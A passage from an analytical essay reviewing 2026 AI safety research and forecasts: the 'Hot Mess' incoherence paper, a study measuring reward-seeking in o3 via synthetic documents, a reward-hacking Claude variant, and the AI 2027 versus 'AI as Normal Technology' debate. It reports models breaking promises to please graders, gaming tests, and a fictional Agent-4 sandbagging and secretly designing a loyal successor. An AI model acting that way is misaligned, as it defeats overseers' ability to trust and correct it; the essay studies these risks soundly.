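The difference also determines which defences work. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and gets 20% of them wrong. If its errors are random, so that any question may go wrong on any attempt, asking five times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate to about 6%. If it always gives the same wrong answers to the same fifth of the questions, repeating them doesn't help. Random errors by a thousand copies of a model also tend to cancel out, while a shared tendency leads all the copies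 to err in the same direction.

### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, borrowed a standard formula from statistics to measure how much of a model's error is of each type:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around their own average. The team defined incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

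incoherence = variance / error.

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Suppose two programs guess people's ages from photographs. The first guesses 3 years too high on average, with a variance of 1, so its error is 3² + 1 = 10. The second guesses only 1 year too high on average, but with a variance of 9, so its error is also 1² + 9 = 10. The first has an incoherence of 0.1 and the second 0.9. Subtracting three years from each of the first program's guesses would cut its error to 1. Subtracting one year from each of the second's would only cut its error to 9, but averaging nine independent guesses would cut its variance to 1 and its error to 2.

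Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead asked already trained models each question at least 30 times, since a language model picks its words partly at random. On a multiple-choice question, bias then means settling on the same wrong option, and variance means switching between options.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

The team tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, a general-knowledge exam, real software repairs that automatic tests could check, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. When asked one of the disconnection questions repeatedly, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time.

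Across these tasks, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. The size of the effect varied. On the software repairs, o3-mini started the most coherent and lost coherence fastest, while o4-mini started less coherent and changed less.

Models reason longer about harder questions, and a model that doesn't know the answer may guess, which produces scattered errors. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question in which a model reasoned for longer than usual with those in which it reasoned briefly. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the brief ones but much more incoherent, so the difficulty of the question can't fully explain why longer reasoning is more incoherent.

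It still doesn't follow that long reasoning causes incoherence, since a model that is already confused may reason for longer as a result. If length were the cause, incoherence should have risen when the researchers allowed the models to reason for longer, but it fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

The results for model size are less clear. Larger versions of Qwen3, up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Their remaining errors became more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose because variance shrank more slowly than bias. Hägele and colleagues say this last trend is noisy.

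A small artificial experiment gave a cleaner result. The team trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. This is some evidence that a system may acquire the right goal before it becomes good at pursuing it, although the task is much simpler than running a company's computers.

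The team also reports a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent to the first group seemed less coherent to the second. This is weak evidence because the survey measures impressions, and people may notice contradictions more readily in someone whose views they know well.

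Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. If so, better error correction would reduce much of the danger. In their tests, averaging several attempts reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of attempts. But they point out that an agent acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't undo the first attempt before making the second.

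### Why the conclusion goes too far

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM criticizes the paper's definition of incoherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score almost 1, the maximum, even though it hardly ever goes wrong. A rock, which always does the same thing, would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM asks why a high incoherence score should reassure anyone that a model won't work against them.

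The objection is a good one, because incoherence is a ratio and danger depends on amounts. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, and a larger one has 1 of each. Incoherence has risen from 0.2 to 0.5, even though the larger model is better on both measures. If people also trust the larger model with a hundred times as many decisions, its consistent errors will do more total harm than the small model's did. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that incoherence can rise while total error falls. The problem is in using this ratio to make a forecast about misaligned goals.

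That step is also weak because consistent errors don't require an aim, and varied behavior can still serve one. Someone who always picks the same wrong answer in a chemistry exam has a misconception, while a burglar who tries a different window every night is still trying to get in. Mythos 5 argued in many different ways that its target, which was real, was simulated, but its conclusion hardly changed. Such behavior looks like variance if researchers score the arguments and like bias if they score the conclusion.

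A commenter under RobertM's post found it ridiculous that capable agents might be becoming less coherent when the whole industry is trying to build models that can work on longer and longer tasks. This objection is less convincing, because a model may well complete tasks that its predecessor could not and still fail erratically on the few it can't do.

Other critics accept the data but doubt that one number can summarise it. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the conclusion, since the main one shows only a correlation between incoherence and length of reasoning. According to *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, the measure mixes at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. For example, a model that guesses because it lacks a fact needs better information, while one that forgets its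 instructions halfway through a long job needs better memory, but the measure would count both failures as variance.

RobertM also objects that Hägele and colleagues rule out, by assumption, deceptive models, which behave well when they expect to be tested. Such a model would deliberately answer the test questions correctly, so researchers could learn nothing about its aim from its errors. To detect a hidden aim, they would have to change something relevant to that aim and see whether the model's behavior changes in response.

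### Teaching a model what its grader wants

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this type by researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Developers who use reinforcement learning hope that the model will learn to do what they intended. It might instead learn to do whatever earns a high score from the grader, the automatic process that rates its attempts.

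These two possibilities are hard to tell apart, because both types of model behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the right thing. In an older example, an AI player in a video game earned a reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the player learned to run to the right. Nobody could see the mistake until researchers moved the coin.

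Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader. They wrote a large set of artificial documents, in the style of the ordinary text used to train language models, implying that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

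If a model is a reward-seeker, its behavior should change to follow the grader when the grader's preferences are swapped. If it ignores its grader, the swap should make little difference, or push it towards whatever its developers now seem to want. The researchers therefore define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's beliefs about the grader's preferences cause changes in its behavior. The definition requires only quasi-beliefs.

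They could have stated the grader's preferences in the prompt, but the model might not have believed them, because some were deliberately odd, such as a strong view about which kind of loop a programmer should use. The model might also have recognised the statement as part of a test and done whatever it thought the testers wanted.

### How far later versions sided with the grader

Højmark and colleagues mainly studied OpenAI's o3, using copies that OpenAI had saved at different points in one long run of reinforcement learning. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. In the most striking test, the model promised a supervisor that it would be honest, then found that it could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with each figure based on about 300 attempts.

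| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap between the two conditions is more informative than the rate in each. Before reading any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as in the 87% condition, and the early version broke its promise much more often than in either condition. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much discussion of honesty made both versions more honest in general, but that wouldn't explain why the gap was nearly five times as large for the late version as for the early one.

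The late version could also be honest, keeping its promise 91% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Its good conduct therefore seems to have depended on what it had learned would score well, which would be hard to notice in a test whose grader rewards good conduct.

Across 14 coding tests, the team also taught the models trivial preferences, such as for double quotation marks. Later versions tended to side more with the grader against users or developers. They changed comparatively little when the conflict was between authorities other than the grader, so training had not just made the model more responsive to any stated preference. The trend was stronger on some tests than on others, and it comes from one training run.

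Reading the model's reasoning would not have been enough to detect this. On tests aimed at reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of their written reasoning, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of cases. At least some of those actions must therefore have occurred without any mention of a grader in the reasoning.

The team also compared gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a copy that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Swapping the grader's preferences shifted the original model's behavior by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating copy's by 86. This shows that the method detects reward-seeking where one would expect it. It also suggests that rewarding a model for cheating, as developers do by accident when they design tasks badly, makes it more attentive to graders in general.

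Nobody uses these versions of o3. Developers give models safety training before releasing them, so models on sale might behave quite differently. Bronson Schoen, a co-author, agrees that safety training makes a difference to Anthropic's Claude, but says that early versions of Claude without it show the same tendency as o3. Models can also game a test of reward-seeking if they recognise it, which the artificial documents are meant to prevent. In an example that Højmark and colleagues picked out, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and followed the user, which may mean that it was better behaved or only better at spotting tests.

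Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a related experiment at Anthropic. In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst-designed tasks they could find. The resulting model, Hacker Opus, cheated constantly on graded tasks. Otherwise it was no worse than the normal model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But it would do these things if the researchers told it that it would be graded and put a visible grader in its environment.

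In earlier experiments by Owain Evans and colleagues, training a model to write insecure code made it immoral in general, so it is somewhat reassuring that Hacker Opus behaved badly in only one type of situation. Unfortunately, an agent doing office work or running a laboratory will often be in that type of situation, with a goal, a list of requirements and something checking the result.

### Whether the results conflict

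At first sight, Hägele and colleagues found that models increasingly fail by accident, while Højmark and colleagues found that they increasingly fail in pursuit of a score. Putting the second result into the terms of the first shows that the two are compatible. Suppose that keeping the promise is the right answer, and treat all the attempts as repeats of one situation. If the model breaks its promise in a share p of them, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). They add up to an error of p, so

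incoherence = p(1 − p) / p = 1 − p.

When the late version of o3 believed that the grader rewarded finishing, p was 0.87 and its incoherence was 0.13. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, p was 0.09 and its incoherence was 0.91. By this measure the model was a hot mess only in the second condition, yet in both it did what it believed the grader rewarded about nine times out of ten. Incoherence depends on the standard the researcher chooses, and a model can look erratic by the developers' standard while it closely follows another.

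Hägele and colleagues allow for this. They divide bias into two parts. The first is the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the second is the gap between what its training rewarded and what its developers intended. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, because a multiple-choice question has a definite right answer. They expect it to dominate as models improve if developers specify the reward badly, because greater ability shrinks the other sources of error but not this one. Højmark and colleagues studied a model in such a case.

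The two studies also covered different models and periods. In the summer of 2025, Hägele's team compared models of different sizes, all of them now old. Højmark's team followed one model through increasing amounts of reinforcement learning, which developers have been using on an ever larger scale. Larger size may make failures on hard questions more erratic, while more reinforcement learning may make behaviour more centred on the grader. New models are usually larger and trained with more reinforcement learning.

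Accidents could still be the larger danger for now. But the o3 result casts doubt on the forecast that advanced AI is unlikely to pursue misaligned goals consistently, at least when the goal is scoring well. It doesn't show whether models will have more distant goals. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* notes that copies of a reward-seeking model generally don't share a goal, since each seeks only the reward for its own actions, and that it would take little to satisfy many of them. That makes them easier to defend against than a model with a long-term plan. The Hugging Face agents did cooperate, though, because they thought cooperation would help them score.

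### What more varied training would do

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several AI companies and research groups published in December, offers a mathematical framework for explaining why reinforcement learning would produce an interest in graders. The framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the pressures that make some of a model's traits more common during training and others rarer. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

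An example with invented numbers, much cruder than the framework itself, shows the idea. Suppose a model can do well on a task either by learning a trick that works only on that task or by working out what the grader wants. At the start, the trick is 100 times as common. Both strategies earn full marks, and every 100 rounds of training make a successful strategy twice as common.

With 1,000 rounds on a single task, both strategies double ten times, so the trick stays 100 times as common as the other. If the 1,000 rounds are spread over ten different tasks, each trick gets only 100 rounds and doubles once. Working out what the grader wants helps with all ten tasks, so it still doubles ten times. That makes it 1,024 times as common as it was, and about five times as common as any trick.

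An earlier toy model, in *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is before training, the more varied the training must be for that reasoning to dominate. A reader's comment on the post adds an important condition, that improvement on one task must carry over to others. Otherwise, the general strategy in the example would double only once on each task, and the tricks would stay far ahead. The comment also suggests that reward-seeking may dominate because it improves quickly, since a model that thinks about its reward is more likely to try things that raise it.

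The prediction bears directly on the passage from narrow to general AI. A program that only folds proteins trains on one kind of task, and its developers want it to learn tricks for that task. A general system has to learn thousands of kinds of work, so its developers have to vary its training. If the framework is right, this varied training also favors an interest in graders, and the danger should grow as systems become more general. There is some evidence that the ingredients are already appearing together. OpenAI found that o3 reasoned more about its situation as its capabilities training went on, and that this happened across diverse environments.

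But doing what the user wants also works across many tasks, as long as the graders reward it. Training on varied tasks should therefore favor good general strategies as well as bad ones, and we can tell them apart only where a grader is wrong. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) supports the hopeful side. Models trained on realistic scenarios that rewarded beneficial traits improved on dozens of tests of good conduct, including in areas outside their training, and the improvement held up when people tried to undermine it.

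Paul Christiano, who helped invent training models on human feedback, is much more pessimistic. According to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), models that developers penalise for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. If that is the usual result, penalties will make the problem harder to see, and the danger will grow until somebody finds a better remedy. Redwood Research expects models that seek reward to be fairly manageable at first but to pose an enormous risk of loss of control once they are far more capable than people. In that case the danger would keep rising, with no reason to fall when AGI arrives.

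Jagadeesh and colleagues' results can't yet settle this, because a reward-seeker that had learned what the tests reward would also do well on them. A better test would be to apply Højmark and colleagues' method to the same models before and after the training. If the training worked as hoped, the models should still treat people well after learning that their grader would prefer them not to.

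## Two forecasts of the transition: AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

If training on varied tasks does make models focus more on their graders, people need time to find a remedy before the models become general. Two nearly opposite forecasts of how much time they would have came out in April 2025. "AI 2027", by a team led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a scenario in which AI goes from excellent programmer to superintelligence within a year, and perhaps kills everyone soon afterwards. "AI as Normal Technology", by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did.

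### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month. The scenario draws on trends in computing power and test scores, comments from experts, and about 25 exercises in which people acted out the decisions of companies and governments.

OpenBrain trains its models to be especially good at AI research, because a company that automates its research can build the next model sooner. Kokotajlo's team measures the speedup with a progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 3, the company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in three weeks without AI.

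| Date in the story | What OpenBrain has | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, good at well-defined coding and bad at long tasks | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as the best human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a better, faster and cheaper coder than any human | 4 |
| June 2027 | 250,000 copies of Agent-3 doing most of the research | 10 |
| August 2027 | An AI that beats people at every mental part of AI research | 25 |
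| September 2027 | 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person | 50 |

If each multiplier holds until the next one, OpenBrain makes almost nine years' worth of ordinary progress on algorithms between the start of March and the end of September. Total progress speeds up less, because about half of it normally comes from extra computing power, which grows no faster than before. In March, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, but the pace of its research only quadruples, because there isn't enough computing power to test new ideas quickly.

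In AI 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February, the United States retaliates with cyberattacks, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. In July OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a cheap version of Agent-3. Outside evaluators retrain that version on public data about biological weapons and find it alarmingly helpful to amateurs.

In September the safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. When researchers add random noise to its internals, it gets better at some safety research, as if it had been holding back. But the evidence is circumstantial, DeepCent is two months behind, and Agent-4 already runs OpenBrain's computer security.

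A committee of company managers and government officials must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 secretly designs a successor loyal to itself, which wins the government's trust. The American and Chinese AIs later agree on a sham peace, and in 2030 the system they built together kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, returns to an older model, and builds new models whose reasoning people can read. Humans stay in control, but that control rests with a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials.

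### Where the danger lies in the story

AI Safety Newsletter's *AI Frontiers* identifies deceptive models, a race between countries and the concentration of power as the main risk factors in AI 2027. All three are present in the autumn of 2027, when Agent-4 is clever enough to deceive the people checking it, and those people have some evidence of the deception but are reluctant to stop because they fear China. Kokotajlo's team describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people could have kept control, so the risk of losing control peaks more than two years before the killing begins in 2030.

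In AI 2027, the dangerous period is brief because the process that makes AI dangerous also carries it quickly past the stage at which people could correct it. Agent-3 does work in a day that takes people several days to check, and by September the AIs do a year's worth of research every week. Within months, either the AI is trustworthy or it is too late to correct it. Even if it is trustworthy, the committee could seize power for itself, and that danger doesn't end when superintelligence arrives.

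In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, explains why the team thinks this speed is possible even though factories take a long time to build. Software research happens inside data centres, so it avoids construction delays, regulation and most physical obstacles. The first result could be a data centre full of superintelligences in a world that otherwise looks the same.

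The story is much more speculative about the models' goals than about their abilities, as Kokotajlo's team acknowledges. Agent-3 does whatever looks good to the people and programs that grade it, and the experiments on OpenAI's o3 make that fairly believable. They don't show that such a system would turn into Agent-4, whose copies share the goal of gaining influence and avoiding shutdown. The story also assumes that by spring 2027 models will reason in long lists of numbers that people can't read. If they still reason in honest English, the team says, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the outlook will be more hopeful. This matters in practice, since in 2026 investigators could still learn a great deal from the written reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

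### The dates move back, then forward

The AI 2027 team never all agreed on 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the timing matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed one could be. By publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. The team kept 2027 because he still thought it was the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

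In July 2025 the team corrected its model, which pushed its median date back by about a year and a half. In November the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, declared that AGI was not coming during President Trump's second term. He had argued from the start that the future was very unlikely to unfold exactly as the team described. That is true of any detailed story, and it doesn't tell us whether the years around 2027 will be dangerous. In January, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, complained that news reports about the new dates contained substantial errors.

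Three months later the forecast dates were getting earlier again. The team, now called the AI Futures Project, had begun to forecast an "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moves Kokotajlo's median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028.

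The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), moved the dates slightly closer still and explained a simple way to calculate them. Call the speed-up that AI gives to programmers u, so that u = 2 means they work twice as fast. If u − 1 doubles every D months, the time until the speed-up reaches a level U is

months = D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's estimates are u = 2, D = 5 months and U = 20, which give 21 months, or May 2028. If D is 3.5 months, as a survey of Anthropic's staff suggests after a correction for one unusually strong model, the date becomes November 2027. If programmers today work only 1.04 times as fast with AI, the low end of a METR study, the date becomes spring 2030. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, since METR thinks programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

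The team also tried two other methods, extrapolating the length of the coding tasks that AI can do and extrapolating the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates. This makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, but the same three people chose the inputs for every method. Lifland and colleagues admit that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Halstead, the most cautious of them, gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

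Forecasters shortened their timelines again in November, after METR reported on its work inside Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, which he thinks makes him less bullish than Kokotajlo's team. The scenario's date, its most criticised feature, therefore looks more reasonable at the end of 2026 than it did a year earlier.

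### AI as Normal Technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so calling AI normal doesn't mean it is unimportant. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the picture of AI as something like a new species, which people can only hope to befriend or contain.

*AI as Normal Technology* separates progress into stages that move at different speeds. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan lists the stages as methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. Language models are a method. A code editor with a built-in language model is a product, and early adopters use it to make simple apps for themselves. Adaptation comes when people change how they live or work because of it, for example by having software made to fit each user.

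Each stage has its own obstacles. A method can improve in months, but good test results don't show that a product is useful. The essay's best example is a program meant to warn American hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real use. Adaptation is even slower. Factories took about 40 years to benefit much from electric motors, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the way people worked.

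Suppose that a method takes one year to invent, a product three years to perfect, and adoption and adaptation another 16. An AI that invents new methods instantly would shorten the total from 20 years to 19. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their newsletter post *AGI is not a milestone* that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts.

Kokotajlo's team answers that the first user of an AI that does AI research is the company that made it, which can use it without approval from outside institutions such as hospitals. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether AI research is an exception to the rule that adoption is slow. It is at least a partial exception, because AI companies adopt their own products very quickly. But their research needs experiments, and making an AI good at running a hospital may require learning from real hospitals.

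### What danger remains if AI is normal

Narayanan and Kapoor think that the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. They care more about how much power a system has to change the world than about how clever it is, and they think people can limit that power by deciding what to connect the system to. As AI takes over more tasks, they expect more human work to consist of specifying, monitoring and controlling what it does.

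"AI as Normal Technology" discusses accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, and proposes ordinary ways of handling each. It recommends placing most defences against misuse where the harm would occur. A model asked to write a persuasive email often can't tell whether the sender is a salesman or a fraudster, but an email filter can look for other signs of fraud. On misalignment, it argues that a system would have to prove reliable in minor tasks long before anyone let it make important decisions, and that an AI that took its instructions disastrously literally would fail at that stage.

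*AI as Normal Technology* proposes resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, as a general remedy. It favours many overlapping defences over keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because a few companies or safeguards become single points of failure. It considers catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the dangers. If AI is normal, the paper is more concerned with inequality, lost jobs and the concentration of power. These harms grow with use and have no natural end, so on this view the transition brings a long stretch of ordinary trouble rather than a distinct period of danger.

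The break-ins of 2026 count against one step of the argument. The agents got into other companies' computers although nobody had decided to trust them with access, so a system can harm outsiders before it has proved itself at anything. But the way the incidents ended supports the case for resilience, since Hugging Face cut off its attackers and a student spotted the malicious code that Mythos 5 had submitted. The two groups disagree about whether such defences would cope with a much abler attacker.

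In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that interest in their essay had surged after OpenAI released GPT-5. Some of it apparently came from people the model had disappointed, and they suggested that these people might not quite understand the thesis, which doesn't depend on whether any one model is good. By the same reasoning, the mathematical proofs of 2026 don't refute it. This reasoning is consistent, but it makes the thesis hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the thesis can look almost tautological to those who accept it, and say they state it because so many others believe in superintelligence. The best test would be a large change outside the AI companies within months of a new ability appearing. Narayanan and Kapoor are now expanding the essay into a book.

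### Toner's turbulence

Toner would rather ask what happens during the transition than where it leads. She studied chemical engineering, and compares the transition to a box with hot fluid at the bottom and cold fluid at the top. Anyone who knows some physics can predict that the whole box will eventually be the same temperature. But a simulation of the mixing shows swirls, with very hot and very cold patches surviving until late in the process. Knowing the final average temperature wouldn't help much in predicting what happens next to a molecule in one of those patches.

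She claims that the order in which abilities arrive determines who gains power, who feels threatened, and who can manage the situation. These in turn affect which abilities people develop next. For example, in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain automates coding in March and research soon afterwards, while its methods for checking a model's goals lag behind. If those methods had arrived a year before the automated coder, OpenBrain could have reached superintelligence with much less risk, even with the same rival. Agent-4's existence in September would not have been a crisis, because the safety team could have read its goals.

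Toner also expects people and AI to keep working together for some time, with people doing the tasks AI does badly. This would help researchers who want to use one AI to monitor another, because people would still be involved. It would also make AI advisers important, because if presidents and chief executives keep their jobs but take more and more advice from AI, that advice could change their decisions long before any AI is formally in charge.

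She thinks the danger comes in several bumps, at different times in different fields, and the last may not coincide with AGI. She calls these implications tentative. They are also harder to check than a predicted date, because if the order matters as much as she thinks, the range of possible futures is very wide.

### How the forecasts did in 2026

In August, the AI Futures Project assessed its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the predicted speed. At 75% of that speed, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. The scenario's section on early 2026, headed "Coding Automation", had been about right. Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones, compared with six in the scenario.

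AI 2027 was less accurate about politics. In the story, China's government has begun to merge the country's AI research by mid-2026, but the team found no sign of this. The team's biggest error was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. AI companies' security was also worse than in the story, and real agents were attacking outside companies six months before the fictional Agent-2 first showed that it could. The team graded its own predictions and dropped some older ones from the count, but it did publish its misses.

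The most important evidence is about AI doing AI research. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October, OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

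These shares can be roughly converted into a speedup. If AI does a share p of the work and takes up no human time, the rest takes 1 − p of the original time, and people finish u = 1/(1 − p) times as fast. That is 1.3 times as fast in March and 1.85 times in October. The gain, u − 1, rose from 0.30 to 0.85, so it doubled about every four and a half months, close to the five months that Kokotajlo assumes. This gives his model some support, but the calculation overstates AI's effect, because it ignores the time that researchers spend checking the agents' work and cleaning up failures, and because researchers presumably hand over the tasks they expect agents to manage.

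By the same formula, a large speed-up is hard to reach, because AI has to do 95% of the work for people to work 20 times as fast. If half of a project is monitoring and half is serving code, October's success rates would make the project about 2.1 times as fast, and perfect monitoring would raise that only to 2.7. The tasks AI does worst limit the speed-up, as Toner's view would suggest.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and writer Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue against *AI 2027*. He found that the length of task agents can complete 80% of the time on OpenAI's real work grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario or METR's trend would predict. He thinks the trends mislead because researchers build benchmarks from tasks that a computer can mark, which are tidier than real work. This is a serious objection to dates based on benchmarks,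 though his growth rate comes from four months of data at one company. It is a weaker objection to the method based on speed-ups, which tries to measure real work directly.

Google DeepMind gave the sceptics more support in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind attributed the unusually good results of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment.

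In an interview that The News International reported at the end of November, the DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement (RSI) a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The Random Archivist's personal blog, *2027*, quotes a similar remark from October by Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". The measured index deserves more weight than either remark, because executives have reasons to sound excited about a new model. But a steady index rules out a large speed-up only up to the time of the measurement. An effect that starts small and doubles every few months would not show up in such an index until shortly before it became obvious.

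In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and members of the public had expected far too little progress. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. By September it had solved 94%.

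These results favour *AI 2027*, which predicted fast progress when most forecasters did not. Narayanan and Kapoor can discount a mathematics test because it measures methods, not adoption, but revenue is harder for them to discount. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Customers are buying AI much faster than factory owners bought electric motors, though this doesn't mean they have reorganised their businesses around it.

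*AI 2027* has predicted AI's abilities better than "AI as Normal Technology", though its dates were somewhat early. "Normal technology" still describes how most research inside AI companies works, with people steering nearly everything. The evidence so far doesn't show what will happen when AI can do 95% of the research, because no company is near that point, but it does make it unwise to assume that the point is decades away.

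### Why speed changes the danger

In *AI 2027*, the transition from the first superhuman coder to superintelligence takes nine months. Such a short transition limits how much damage terrorists, rival governments or reckless companies can do, but also how much anyone can learn. Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of the 2026 break-ins. At that pace, people could learn from one such mistake during a nine-month transition and from 17 during a ten-year one.

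A long transition has the opposite problem, because some dangers add up for as long as it lasts. Suppose people have a 20% chance of losing control of AI in a nine-month transition but only 5% in a ten-year one, because they have more time to correct faults. Suppose also that terrorists using AI add a hazard of 1% a year. By the survival formula for hazard rates, the fast transition has a total risk of 21% and the slow one 14%. If terrorists add 2% a year instead, the slow transition has a risk of 22%, slightly more than the fast one.

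These invented figures favour speed too much because they include the danger from terrorists only during the transition. The design tools that are already public will still be available afterwards. If that danger continues at the same rate on both paths, it adds equally to both over the ten years, and the slow path is safer at any rate of terrorism. Speed helps only if superintelligence would end the other dangers, for example by providing very good defences against new diseases.

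AI could also speed up the learning. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, AI systems do most of the safety research and finish in months what would have taken human researchers many years. But people have to check that research if they don't yet trust the AI that did it, and the amount they can read and understand in a month doesn't grow with the progress multiplier. A company at a multiplier of 50 could have plenty of safety research without a good way to tell whether it is right.

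Kokotajlo's team wants a slower transition than the one it predicts. In Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), his co-author Thomas Larsen says development should take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year". Rodriguez and Cox describe the team's second scenario, in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 after the United States and China agree to prevent a runaway explosion of machine intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar pace without a treaty. Either way, a slow decade gives people the chance to learn only if somebody is looking for faults. Anthropic found its January break-in because another company's disclosure had prompted it to search.

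## Nuclear weapons: whether a dangerous period ends

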